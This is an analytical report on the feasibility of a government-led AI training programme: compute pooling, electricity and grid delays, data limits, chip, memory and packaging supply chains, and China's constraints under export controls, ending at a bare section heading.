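A national project could pool existing chips. Berg and Ho estimate that bringing American AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, equivalent to about a year of growth. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so there is plenty to pool. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, it will reach about 125 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that half of AI capacity will be in the United States. On that basis, 27 million H100-equivalents would be less than half of the American stock.

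Pooling chips gives a project a one-off gain in compute, at the expense of other users. Epoch AI reports that AI power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). A government that took nearly half of the country's chips for 100 days would have to interrupt some of this work. Interrupting experiments would also slow the search for better methods that would benefit the project itself.

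Pooling could matter even more in China, where fewer chips are available. Dean projected that China would hold roughly 12% of the world's AI compute through 2027 but combine it into a single national effort. The share of world compute devoted to China's most advanced AI would then rise from about 2% to 12%, a sixfold increase on top of any growth in total world compute.

A government can also give its own orders priority over other buyers' orders. Berg and Ho suggest that the US do this under the Defense Production Act to obtain generating equipment and power from existing plants. The government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a priority order takes a turbine from a utility or a rival data centre rather than adding one to the supply, so the project grows faster than the country's total capacity does.

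Easier permitting can increase the total power available, often at little public cost. According to Epoch AI, US environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018. A government willing to accept the emissions could also draw more power from existing coal plants without waiting for new plants. In 2024 Epoch AI noted that American coal plants were running at about half their capacity, down from 70% in 2008.

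The state can also bear risk. The $725 billion is evidence that private investors have already accepted a great deal of it, so public backing adds most where they still hesitate. That is likely to include power plants and transmission lines, which take years to build and much longer than chips to pay for themselves.

### Electricity and construction

Data centres can be built faster than the grid that supplies them. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Moving bits instead of watts* that a large data centre can open within one to two years, whereas a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build. New data centres wait five to seven years for a connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster, and some in the United Kingdom wait more than ten. New power plants also wait to connect. In 2024 Epoch AI put their average wait in the United States at five years,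 and the delivery time for a transformer, which changes the voltage of the supply, at up to two years.

On-site generation avoids the grid queue but has delays of its own. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that developers could build gas plants in under two years, though the most recent American power stations above three gigawatts had taken about five. Equipment has since become scarce, and Qu and colleagues report that buyers of gas turbines face multi-year delays for critical components. Buying the output of an existing plant is quicker, but other customers usually have contracts for it already. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the deal to 300, arguing that it avoided shared grid costs.

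On-site power is also expensive. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a data centre that generates its own electricity costs $17.70 per watt of computing equipment to build, excluding chips. An 18.5-gigawatt project has nearly 17 gigawatts of computing equipment after overheads, so construction would cost about $300 billion. That is roughly twice the $146 billion that Berg and Ho leave over three years for everything except hardware.

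Qu and colleagues estimated the extent of these delays worldwide by combining four scenarios for data-centre growth with nine for climate policy on a map of more than 240,000 high-voltage lines. Even after local grids and on-site plants had expanded, 10–15% of the world's data-centre capacity still faced connection delays in 2030. The share depends heavily on climate policy, because wind and solar power need more transmission. The map is meant to identify congested areas, not to simulate power flows fully. Still, the result suggests that grid delays slow the industry without stopping it. A national project with priority could probably avoid these delays, but other projects would be delayed instead.

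In the same model, building data centres where power is plentiful and sending the work there by fibre-optic cable would bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity online. Training is well suited to remote sites because no user is waiting for an answer. But nearly half of the relocated capacity would leave the United States, much of it for Canada, so a government that wants its chips on its own territory would lose part of the benefit.

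Within a country, the strain that data centres put on the power system varies widely by region. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, compare the expected 2030 demand of six large companies' data centres with each region's generating capacity. The ratio is above 0.25, their threshold for high stress, in Oregon and nearly 0.5 in Ireland, but below 0.10 in Texas. They used language models to extract the companies' plans from reports and news coverage, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the ranking.

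Berg and Ho consider enlarging one of two planned sites, Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, to 7.4 gigawatts with electricity taken from nearby plants. This would use only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%. Texas might manage that, but in Pennsylvania the government would be taking power from a large part of the state's economy. Spreading the training run over several sites would ease the problem.

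PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts if trends continue. The project would need about twice as much, 18.5 gigawatts, nearly three years earlier. The United States has already added capacity this quickly, with a net gain of 250 gigawatts of gas-fired power between 2000 and 2010, according to Epoch AI. At that average rate, adding 18.5 gigawatts would take about nine months.

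More recent growth in American generating capacity has left less to spare. Dean expected the total to rise from 1,280 gigawatts in 2025 to 1,350 in 2027, and the country's AI data centres to need 50 gigawatts by then. China appears to have more spare capacity. In Qu and colleagues' model, about 90% of the data-centre capacity that moves to China can use the public grid, because of the power plants and transmission lines built there recently. Electricity is therefore more likely to limit a crash programme in the United States than one in China, where the supply of advanced chips is the more pressing problem.

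### Lead times and trial runs

Larger projects also take longer to start. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, because at each scale the developer has to build something it could previously rent or buy.

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
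| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

When Epoch AI made this argument in 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

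A three-year budget of $732 billion is well beyond the threshold for new chip factories. But if the American project had begun in mid-2025, a factory started immediately would have opened in 2029 or 2030, too late for a training run in 2027. The chips for that run could have come only from existing factories, some of them expanded. This is another reason to expect the project to take chips from other buyers in its early years. A government planning for the 2030s could do more to increase the supply.

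Epoch AI acknowledges there is little evidence on how far money can shorten these times. In the main text it adds a year per tenfold increase, but in a caveat near the end it gives eight months and says the true figure could be four. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the funding, and Epoch AI lists a national project as one way to shorten the schedule.

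So far, the predicted slowdown is hard to see in developers' spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. But the leading developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of existing capacity, which postpones the effect of long construction times.

Researchers also need time. Before a very large training run, developers do smaller ones to check that their methods still work at greater scale. Berg and Ho suggest that this work is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected and needed much more human effort. Going from Grok 3 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require almost three tenfold steps, which the project would probably take one at a time.

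The trial runs would fit into the schedule, because the first year's chips would provide a quarter of the project's final capacity and could complete a run one-tenth of the final size in 40 days. The time needed to find out why a run went badly is harder to predict. Some faults may also appear only at full scale, so they would not be found until the final run. A state can bear the cost of a failed run more easily than a company can, but it would still lose the 100 days spent on the run.

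### Training data

By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens of public text and code, according to Epoch AI, and the whole indexed web had about 500 trillion after deduplication. Training once on each of those 500 trillion tokens would support a run of 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The project would therefore reach and exceed the limit of web text, reaching it about two years sooner than a developer on the normal trend.

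Much of that text is not worth using. FineWeb, a public dataset drawn from the web, contains only about 15% of the tokens collected for it. If the project kept 20% of the web, or 100 trillion tokens, it would have to train on each token about eight times. Epoch AI's most optimistic case allows ten passes, so this might be possible.

Pictures and video could add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, though it's uncertain how much they improve a model's use of language. Models can also generate text for training. Epoch AI estimates that generating good enough text would take about as much compute as training on it, which would leave about 1 × 10^29 FLOP for the training run itself. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

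A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, is more pessimistic. It argues that after 2027–2029, growth in training compute will slow to between a third and a quarter of its present rate, at about the same time as natural text runs out. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, as the post suggests, further progress could take decades. Dean forecast that developers would respond by starting no large first-stage runs in 2027 and spending most training compute on the later stages. A government that built its programme around one enormous run on web text could find that the best developers no longer trained models that way.

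### Distance and communication delays

If no single site has enough power, the project can divide a training run among several. The model updates its parameters after each batch of training text, so the sites have to exchange results once per batch. Epoch AI considers an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking major American data centres. Signals would take 110 milliseconds to complete each exchange, which would allow about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, a run could reach about 6 × 10^31 FLOP before distance alone limited it.

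The amount of data the sites must exchange is a more practical problem. For a model with 41 trillion parameters, each exchange would involve about 650 trillion bits. To finish in 100 days with batches of the same size, the sites would have to complete an update every 0.6 seconds. Even if the chips keep computing while the data travels, that requires about 1.3 petabits (1.3 × 10^15 bits) per second, roughly the capacity of 25 of the fastest network switches available in 2024. Epoch AI expects 4 to 20 petabits per second to be achievable by 2030, at a modest cost compared with the chips. A well-funded programme can therefore ease the limits that distance places on training.

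Delays inside a data centre create a stricter limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate it from the steps that a computer can't perform in parallel. A model processes each batch through its layers in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the corrections. In their simplified model, each layer requires two matrix multiplications in each direction. With L layers and a minimum delay of t per multiplication, a batch takes at least 4Lt. A model with N parameters needs 20N tokens, or 20N/b batches if each holds b tokens. The whole run therefore takes at least:

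minimum time = 80 × N × L × t / b

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers, 4 million tokens per batch and a delay of 9 microseconds. The minimum training time for a model with 41 trillion parameters is then about eight and a half days, well within a 100-day run. Minimum time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, and compute in proportion to N², so a 100-day run can use at most about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. In their fuller simulation of three months of training, the limit is around 10^31 FLOP, or 50 times the size of the proposed run. Larger batches, fewer layers or shorter delays could raise this limit, but more chips cannot.

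Chips begin to lose efficiency much earlier. As a developer divides a model among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every piece of data it exchanges. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that with ordinary networks, utilisation starts to fall above about 10^28 FLOP, one-twentieth of the proposed run. Adding chips beyond that point still helps, but each one contributes less. In one typical case, 16 times as many chips do only eight times as much work.

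Faster networks already on sale in 2024 would raise the threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. Berg and Ho's assumption of 40% utilisation is therefore plausible only if the project buys such networks. The thresholds could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They depend on the square of quantities such as batch size, and nobody knows exactly how large batches can get before further increases stop helping.

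### Two forecasts checked against 2026

These estimates extend current trends by several years, so the accuracy of earlier ones matters. Epoch AI predicted in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first constraint and chips as the second. It expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year. Sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If better chips account for 1.35-fold of that, the rate Dean assumes, chip production has grown by about 85% a year, near the top of Epoch's predicted range.

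The forecast for power was too low. It projected growth from 3 gigawatts of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 to about 30 in the United States by 2030, which implies less than 7 by the end of 2025. If half of Stanford's 29.6 gigawatts was American, the actual figure was about 15. The forecast for a single campus was 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle has already passed 1 gigawatt. Developers have evidently found ways around some of the grid delays, although this doesn't show that they could double their pace again.

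Dean's forecast, from April 2025, gives yearly figures that are easier to check.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold |
| World stock of H100-equivalents, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 50 million if growth continues |
| Power for AI data centres, 2025 | 15 GW | 29.6 GW |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | $725 billion planned by four US companies for all purposes |
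| Leading AI company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | Anthropic: close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter |

The forecast was close but slightly low on chips and money, and it predicted only half the actual power. Since the number of chips was nearly right, the power error came mainly from allowing too few watts per chip. This is another reason to doubt the 7.4-gigawatt figure, which works out to less than 300 watts per H100-equivalent, whereas Dean's own figure for 2025 was 750.

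Neither success proves that the trends will last until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also finds continued growth feasible, but lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. An Apollo-sized budget may make the most difference if investors lose confidence, because a government could replace their money with its own.

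Forecasts of training-run size are the hardest to check because developers seldom disclose it. Dean expected the leading company to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP, in 16-bit arithmetic, by May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, used half as much. One model is a weak test, but the gap is what one would expect if companies had the chips and divided them among more uses than Dean assumed.

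Dean also expected a private company to complete a run equivalent to 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic by March 2027. The national project's 2 × 10^29 would be five times larger, about the gain that Berg and Ho expect from pooling alone. If private runs are smaller than he forecast because companies spread their chips over many uses, a state could gain more by concentrating the chips, but it would also have to interrupt more of their current work.

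## Supply-chain evidence on chips, memory and chipmaking machines

The estimates of national projects assume that a government with enough money or authority can get the chips it wants. Supply-chain analysts estimate how many chips the world's factories can make by counting wafers, memory stacks and machine orders. Their work is the best evidence on which input is scarce now, but it is weaker as a forecast because much of the data comes from companies that profit when customers expect a shortage.

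### From lithography machine to server

Nvidia's Rubin chip, which began shipping in volume in the autumn of 2026, is made using lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. Waiting times for chipmaking equipment in general have risen to as long as eight months, from three to six, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. By July 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first planned.

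TSMC makes Rubin's circuits with its 3-nanometre process, which is named for a generation of technology rather than the size of any part of the chip. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that the company's output on this process had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month by June but still fell short of demand. TSMC has since announced another 3-nanometre factory, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona plant is complete, and the plant should start up in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October results call.

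Each wafer is cut into dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. A machine can print a die of at most about 850 square millimetres, and each Rubin chip joins two dies of nearly that size. About 65 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer, enough for 32 Rubin chips if none of the dies had a defect.

The dies also need HBM, which manufacturers build from thin chips of DRAM, ordinary computer working memory. SK Hynix of South Korea took 58% of the world's HBM revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and the American company Micron took 21% each, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). New capacity takes years to build. In August SK Hynix broke ground on a plant in Indiana that will only stack and package memory made in Korea, and it expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2029.

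TSMC then mounts the dies and the memory on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires, in a process called CoWoS. Tom's Hardware gives CoWoS capacity as about 106,000 wafers a month for 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* gives more than 130,000 and 200,000. All of TSMC's own packaging lines are in Taiwan, so the company flies its Arizona wafers there for packaging, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, an Italian report. A government that attracts a chip factory may therefore still depend on another country for the finished chips.

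Testing follows, and Rubin could need up to seven times as much test-machine time as the H100's generation. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the chips into servers and racks. This last step is quick, with Nvidia's biggest customers taking about a month to bring their first Rubin systems into production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

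### The scarcest input outside China

Wafers, packaging and memory are all in short supply. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that TSMC could not meet demand in the third quarter for its 3-nanometre wafers, its newer 2-nanometre wafers or its CoWoS packaging. But if memory runs out first, extra wafers go into storage.

Buyers' behaviour suggests that memory is the main constraint. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers more than tripled in six months, from $119 billion to $390 billion, and the company attributes the latest $111 billion mainly to multiyear memory deals. Early reports gave Rubin Ultra, a future Nvidia flagship chip, a terabyte of HBM, but Epoch AI notes that the company is now exploring versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Nvidia would have little reason to cut memory if its main problem were a lack of wafers.

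Growth rates support the same conclusion, with DRAM expected to grow more slowly than CoWoS packaging or 2-nanometre chips. SK Hynix expects factory capacity to limit DRAM market growth to about 25% in 2027, according to 조's Korean report, *SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망*. The two estimates for CoWoS imply growth of 54% or 114%, and TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometre output, though from a small base. HBM can grow faster than DRAM as a whole because manufacturers can take capacity from ordinary memory. SK Hynix expects PC and phone sales to fall partly because of this shift.

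Profits are another clue to which input is scarcest, since its owner can charge the most for it. SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 59% at TSMC.

Some evidence suggests that wafers, rather than memory, are the binding constraint. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was working to expand its supply of wafers, substrates (the boards under the chips) and advanced packaging (IT Masters Mag, *Nvidia Q3 2027*). She didn't name memory, possibly because Nvidia had already signed its memory contracts. TSMC also expects its supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after checking whether its customers will have the power and money to use the chips (박 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Memory is still probably the binding constraint in late 2026, with advanced wafers close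 behind. Packaging is also tight, but spending is easing that shortage faster. Nvidia has agreed to deals worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and the substrate maker Kinsus will raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold (Hardwareluxx, *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*).

### How long the memory shortage will last

In August 2026 SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he expected the memory shortage to last until the end of 2030. The company repeated the forecast in October, when it reported record profits.

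SK Hynix would benefit from predicting a shortage whether or not the prediction is true. Customers who fear a shortage accept higher prices and longer contracts, and investors are more willing to fund expansion. The company raised $26.5 billion by listing its shares on Nasdaq in July and is pursuing a $720 billion expansion, according to 财联社's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026), a Chinese report. By late October its shares had fallen by just over half from their peak on fears that AI spending would slow. Kwak has also changed his forecast. In July he said that demand would exceed capacity even after 2030, according to 권 (2026), in *곽노정 "2027년 메모리 공급난 역대 최악"…美·日·동남아 팹 검토*. Seven weeks later he expected supply and demand to be better balanced after 2030.

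*The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that customers have nevertheless backed the forecast with long-term agreements for more than half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028. Supply is also unlikely to recover quickly because new factories take a long time to build. However, the agreements SK Hynix cites stop in 2028, and memory makers have a history of expanding together and creating a glut. Kwak argues that any glut will be milder this time because manufacturers now tailor HBM to particular customers and can anticipate demand. That may prevent some overbuilding, but it would not protect the company if its customers cut their spending. The Bank of Korea estimates that a cut by large American technology companies could lower South Korea's exports by up to $100 billion.

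The claim of a shortage is therefore well supported until 2028 but much more speculative for 2029 and 2030. A government that starts buying chips now has to compete for the memory that other customers have not yet booked.

### What export controls took from China

China has no legal access to the best technology for several of these steps. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine there. American rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, and in December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China.

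For two years, Huawei obtained much of what it needed for its Ascend AI chips despite export controls. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of the rules. Epoch AI reports that the orders went through a shell company. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the memory controls. In all, Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips.

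China can still buy some older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses them for its 7-nanometre-class processes. These machines can't print lines as fine and closely spaced as SMIC needs in a single exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern for a layer into several parts and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure can add a defect or land slightly out of place. If a chip had 20 fine layers and each exposure spoiled 0.5% of the dies, 90% of the dies would survive with one exposure per layer, but only 67% would survive with four.

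The extra passes also take time. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

### Why large dies suffer most

Defects do more harm to AI chips than to phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

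yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies are good for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 square millimetres. That implies D = 0.0026, or about one defect for every 384 square millimetres. The table uses the same density for larger dies, with a standard approximation for how many fit on a round wafer.

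| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | 400 | 35% | 143 | 51 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the largest printable | 800 | 12% | 65 | 8 |

An 800-square-millimetre die is about six times as large as the phone chip, but a wafer yields only one-fortieth as many good ones. Each Ascend contains two dies, so a wafer yields enough for about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. This difference probably explains why Huawei made the 950's dies 40% smaller than the 910C's.

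SMIC does not publish its yields, so the 70% is an assumption. The formula also underestimates how many large AI dies are usable, because they contain many identical arithmetic units and a designer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. The comparison between die sizes is more reliable than any single percentage. Process improvements help large AI dies more than phone chips. If SMIC halved its defects, the phone chip's yield would rise from 70% to 84%, and the Ascend 950 die's from 35% to 59%.

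### Memory or wafers: a claim from 2025

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that memory had replaced SMIC's wafers as the limit on Huawei's production of Ascend AI chips. They expected SMIC to have enough capacity for millions of Ascends, but they also expected China to use up its foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) soon. They forecast that CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascends that year with enough memory, but fewer than a million without more foreign HBM.

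Huawei is making more than they expected. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

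The forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was nearly right, but Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers, so the match is not independent confirmation. Patel and colleagues got the total wrong because Huawei found a way to use worse memory. They had dismissed ordinary memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt. In this stage the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches, so slow memory matters less. Huawei saved its HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to training and to writing the answer.

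The claim that wafers were plentiful is harder to check, because Liang and Li found Chinese designers competing for SMIC's production lines in 2026. At the yields above, and if a fifth of chips fail in packaging, 1.5 million Ascends need about 11,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, of which Huawei would take less than a fifth. However, SMIC's reported goal of a fivefold increase to 100,000 a month implies a starting capacity of only 20,000, and Huawei would take more than half of that. In that case, both accounts could be right, with memory limiting Huawei's best chips and wafers limiting the smaller designers that SMIC serves after Huawei.

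Demand is not limiting Huawei's AI-chip sales. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expected about $12 billion in AI-chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and that the price of its 950PR chip had risen by about 20%. Nvidia, its main foreign rival, has since left the Chinese market. In November Nvidia said it would stop shipping even the older chips it had a licence to sell there, according to Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'*.

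### Huawei's plans to 2031

Epoch AI's study of Huawei compares the company's published plans with Nvidia's and puts their 2026 output at 880,000 and 23 million H100-equivalents, respectively. Huawei's share is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimates. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power.

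The Ascend 950 peaks at 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half the rate of an H100. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and Nvidia's later H200. The two comparisons may differ because the Ascend doubles its rate on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't process directly. The Ascend 950's peak rate is less than a sixth of that of Nvidia's 2025 B300. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5-fold in 2027.

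Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process can provide little of this gain, since it should fit only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre. Huawei will have to use larger dies or put more of them in each package, and both increase the risk of failures. If the plan succeeds, the 970 will come close to a chip that Nvidia released in late 2024.

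Epoch AI then estimates how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It models CXMT's HBM output as growing from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and assumes that Huawei gets most of it. The resulting gap with Nvidia has two parts.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
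| Total computing power | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

Memory is China's larger problem in 2026, but by 2028 the weak performance of each chip matters almost as much. China's progress in memory offsets only part of its disadvantage, because Nvidia will be getting more computation out of each gigabyte.

In this scenario Huawei makes just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, because new domestic supply has only replaced the stockpile, which is gone by then. Huawei could also make more chips that use ordinary memory, but its plans to 2029 include none. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

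Huawei's output could grow rapidly after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China's memory makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be at least twelve times its 2028 output, whereas the world's recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year would bring about a sixfold increase over the same two years. Huawei's 2030 output would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this calculation much rougher than the others because it has to guess the specifications of a chip that Huawei has not described.

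Huawei's plans for the years after 2030 rely on LogicFolding, its name for stacking two or more layers of circuits. Huawei reports that its 2026 phone chip fits 54% more transistors in the same area. It plans to bring the method to AI chips with the Ascend 990 in 2030, and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Large dies make this difficult. At the yields above, both layers would work in half of the stacks made from Kirin dies, but in only about 12% of those made from Ascend 950 dies, before counting bonding failures. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip. Nvidia expects to stack more advanced layers in 2028.

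These comparisons count peak arithmetic, which favours Nvidia. Measured by the rate at which chips can read their memory, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei is also good at connecting chips and plans systems that link 8,192 of them, although distant chips may have to share congested connections. Its software is a disadvantage, because engineers have more trouble getting full performance from an Ascend chip than from an Nvidia one. Epoch AI also compares only Huawei and Nvidia, which leaves out chips from other Chinese designers and from Google. These factors seem too small to make up for a hundredfold difference, but the exact percentages are unreliable. The smuggling figures, for instance, are based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

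### What the state's money has bought

China's main instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. The state and its partners set up the first phase in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, the second in 2019 with 204 billion and the third in 2024 with 344 billion. The three phases total roughly $95 billion over a decade, some of which the fund has yet to invest. TSMC alone plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. The fund understates China's total state support, since local governments and state banks also put in money, but the comparison suggests that China is not outspending the leading chipmakers.

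Memory is one of the better results. The third phase put $2 billion into CXMT, and Patel and colleagues expected the company to make just under 15% of the world's DRAM in 2026. They also attribute its rise to hiring engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, learning parts of the process from foreign equipment makers, and buying years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected controls. The fund's money helped pay for a method already available to anyone who could buy the machines and hire the people.

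A company called HSMC planned a 128-billion-yuan factory in Wuhan with local government backing, but collapsed without making a commercial chip. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and several managers of the firm that ran its investments. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the fund-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for corruption. These cases show weak control over public money, but not how much of it was lost. Unigroup's memory business, YMTC, still became a serious manufacturer. Corruption may have made Chinese chips more expensive, but it doesn't explain why SMIC lacks EUV machines.

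### Why some steps take two years and others ten

Spending adds capacity fastest where a buyer can order a proven machine, and packaging is the clearest example. TSMC can roughly double its CoWoS packaging capacity in a year or two, and China can do something similar because export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies together. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, made 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI thinks access to bonding tools is probably one reason Huawei chose LogicFolding.

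A memory or wafer factory takes longer because the owner has to build it, fill it with hundreds of tools and then raise the yield. Engineers raise the yield by running wafers, finding faults and changing the process. They can inspect a wafer partway through, but they can't tell whether the finished chip works until the end. SMIC's cycle takes eight months, so it gets three complete rounds of results in two years, while TSMC gets eight. A company that spends more can start more wafers at once, but it can't make the first batch finish sooner.

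China's EUV project is slower still, because China has no EUV machine it can buy and the project's suppliers also have to develop the parts. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, had completed a prototype earlier that year. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

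ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, but chipmakers began volume production with EUV only around 2019. China could be quicker because it knows that the method works and has hired people who helped to develop it. Even so, a first working chip would be an early milestone, because China would still have to build the many machines a factory needs and make them run reliably day and night. The lack of EUV is therefore a hard limit on a programme judged in 2028, but spending has already begun to ease the shortage of HBM.

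## Historical cases of wartime production, crash programmes and state computing projects

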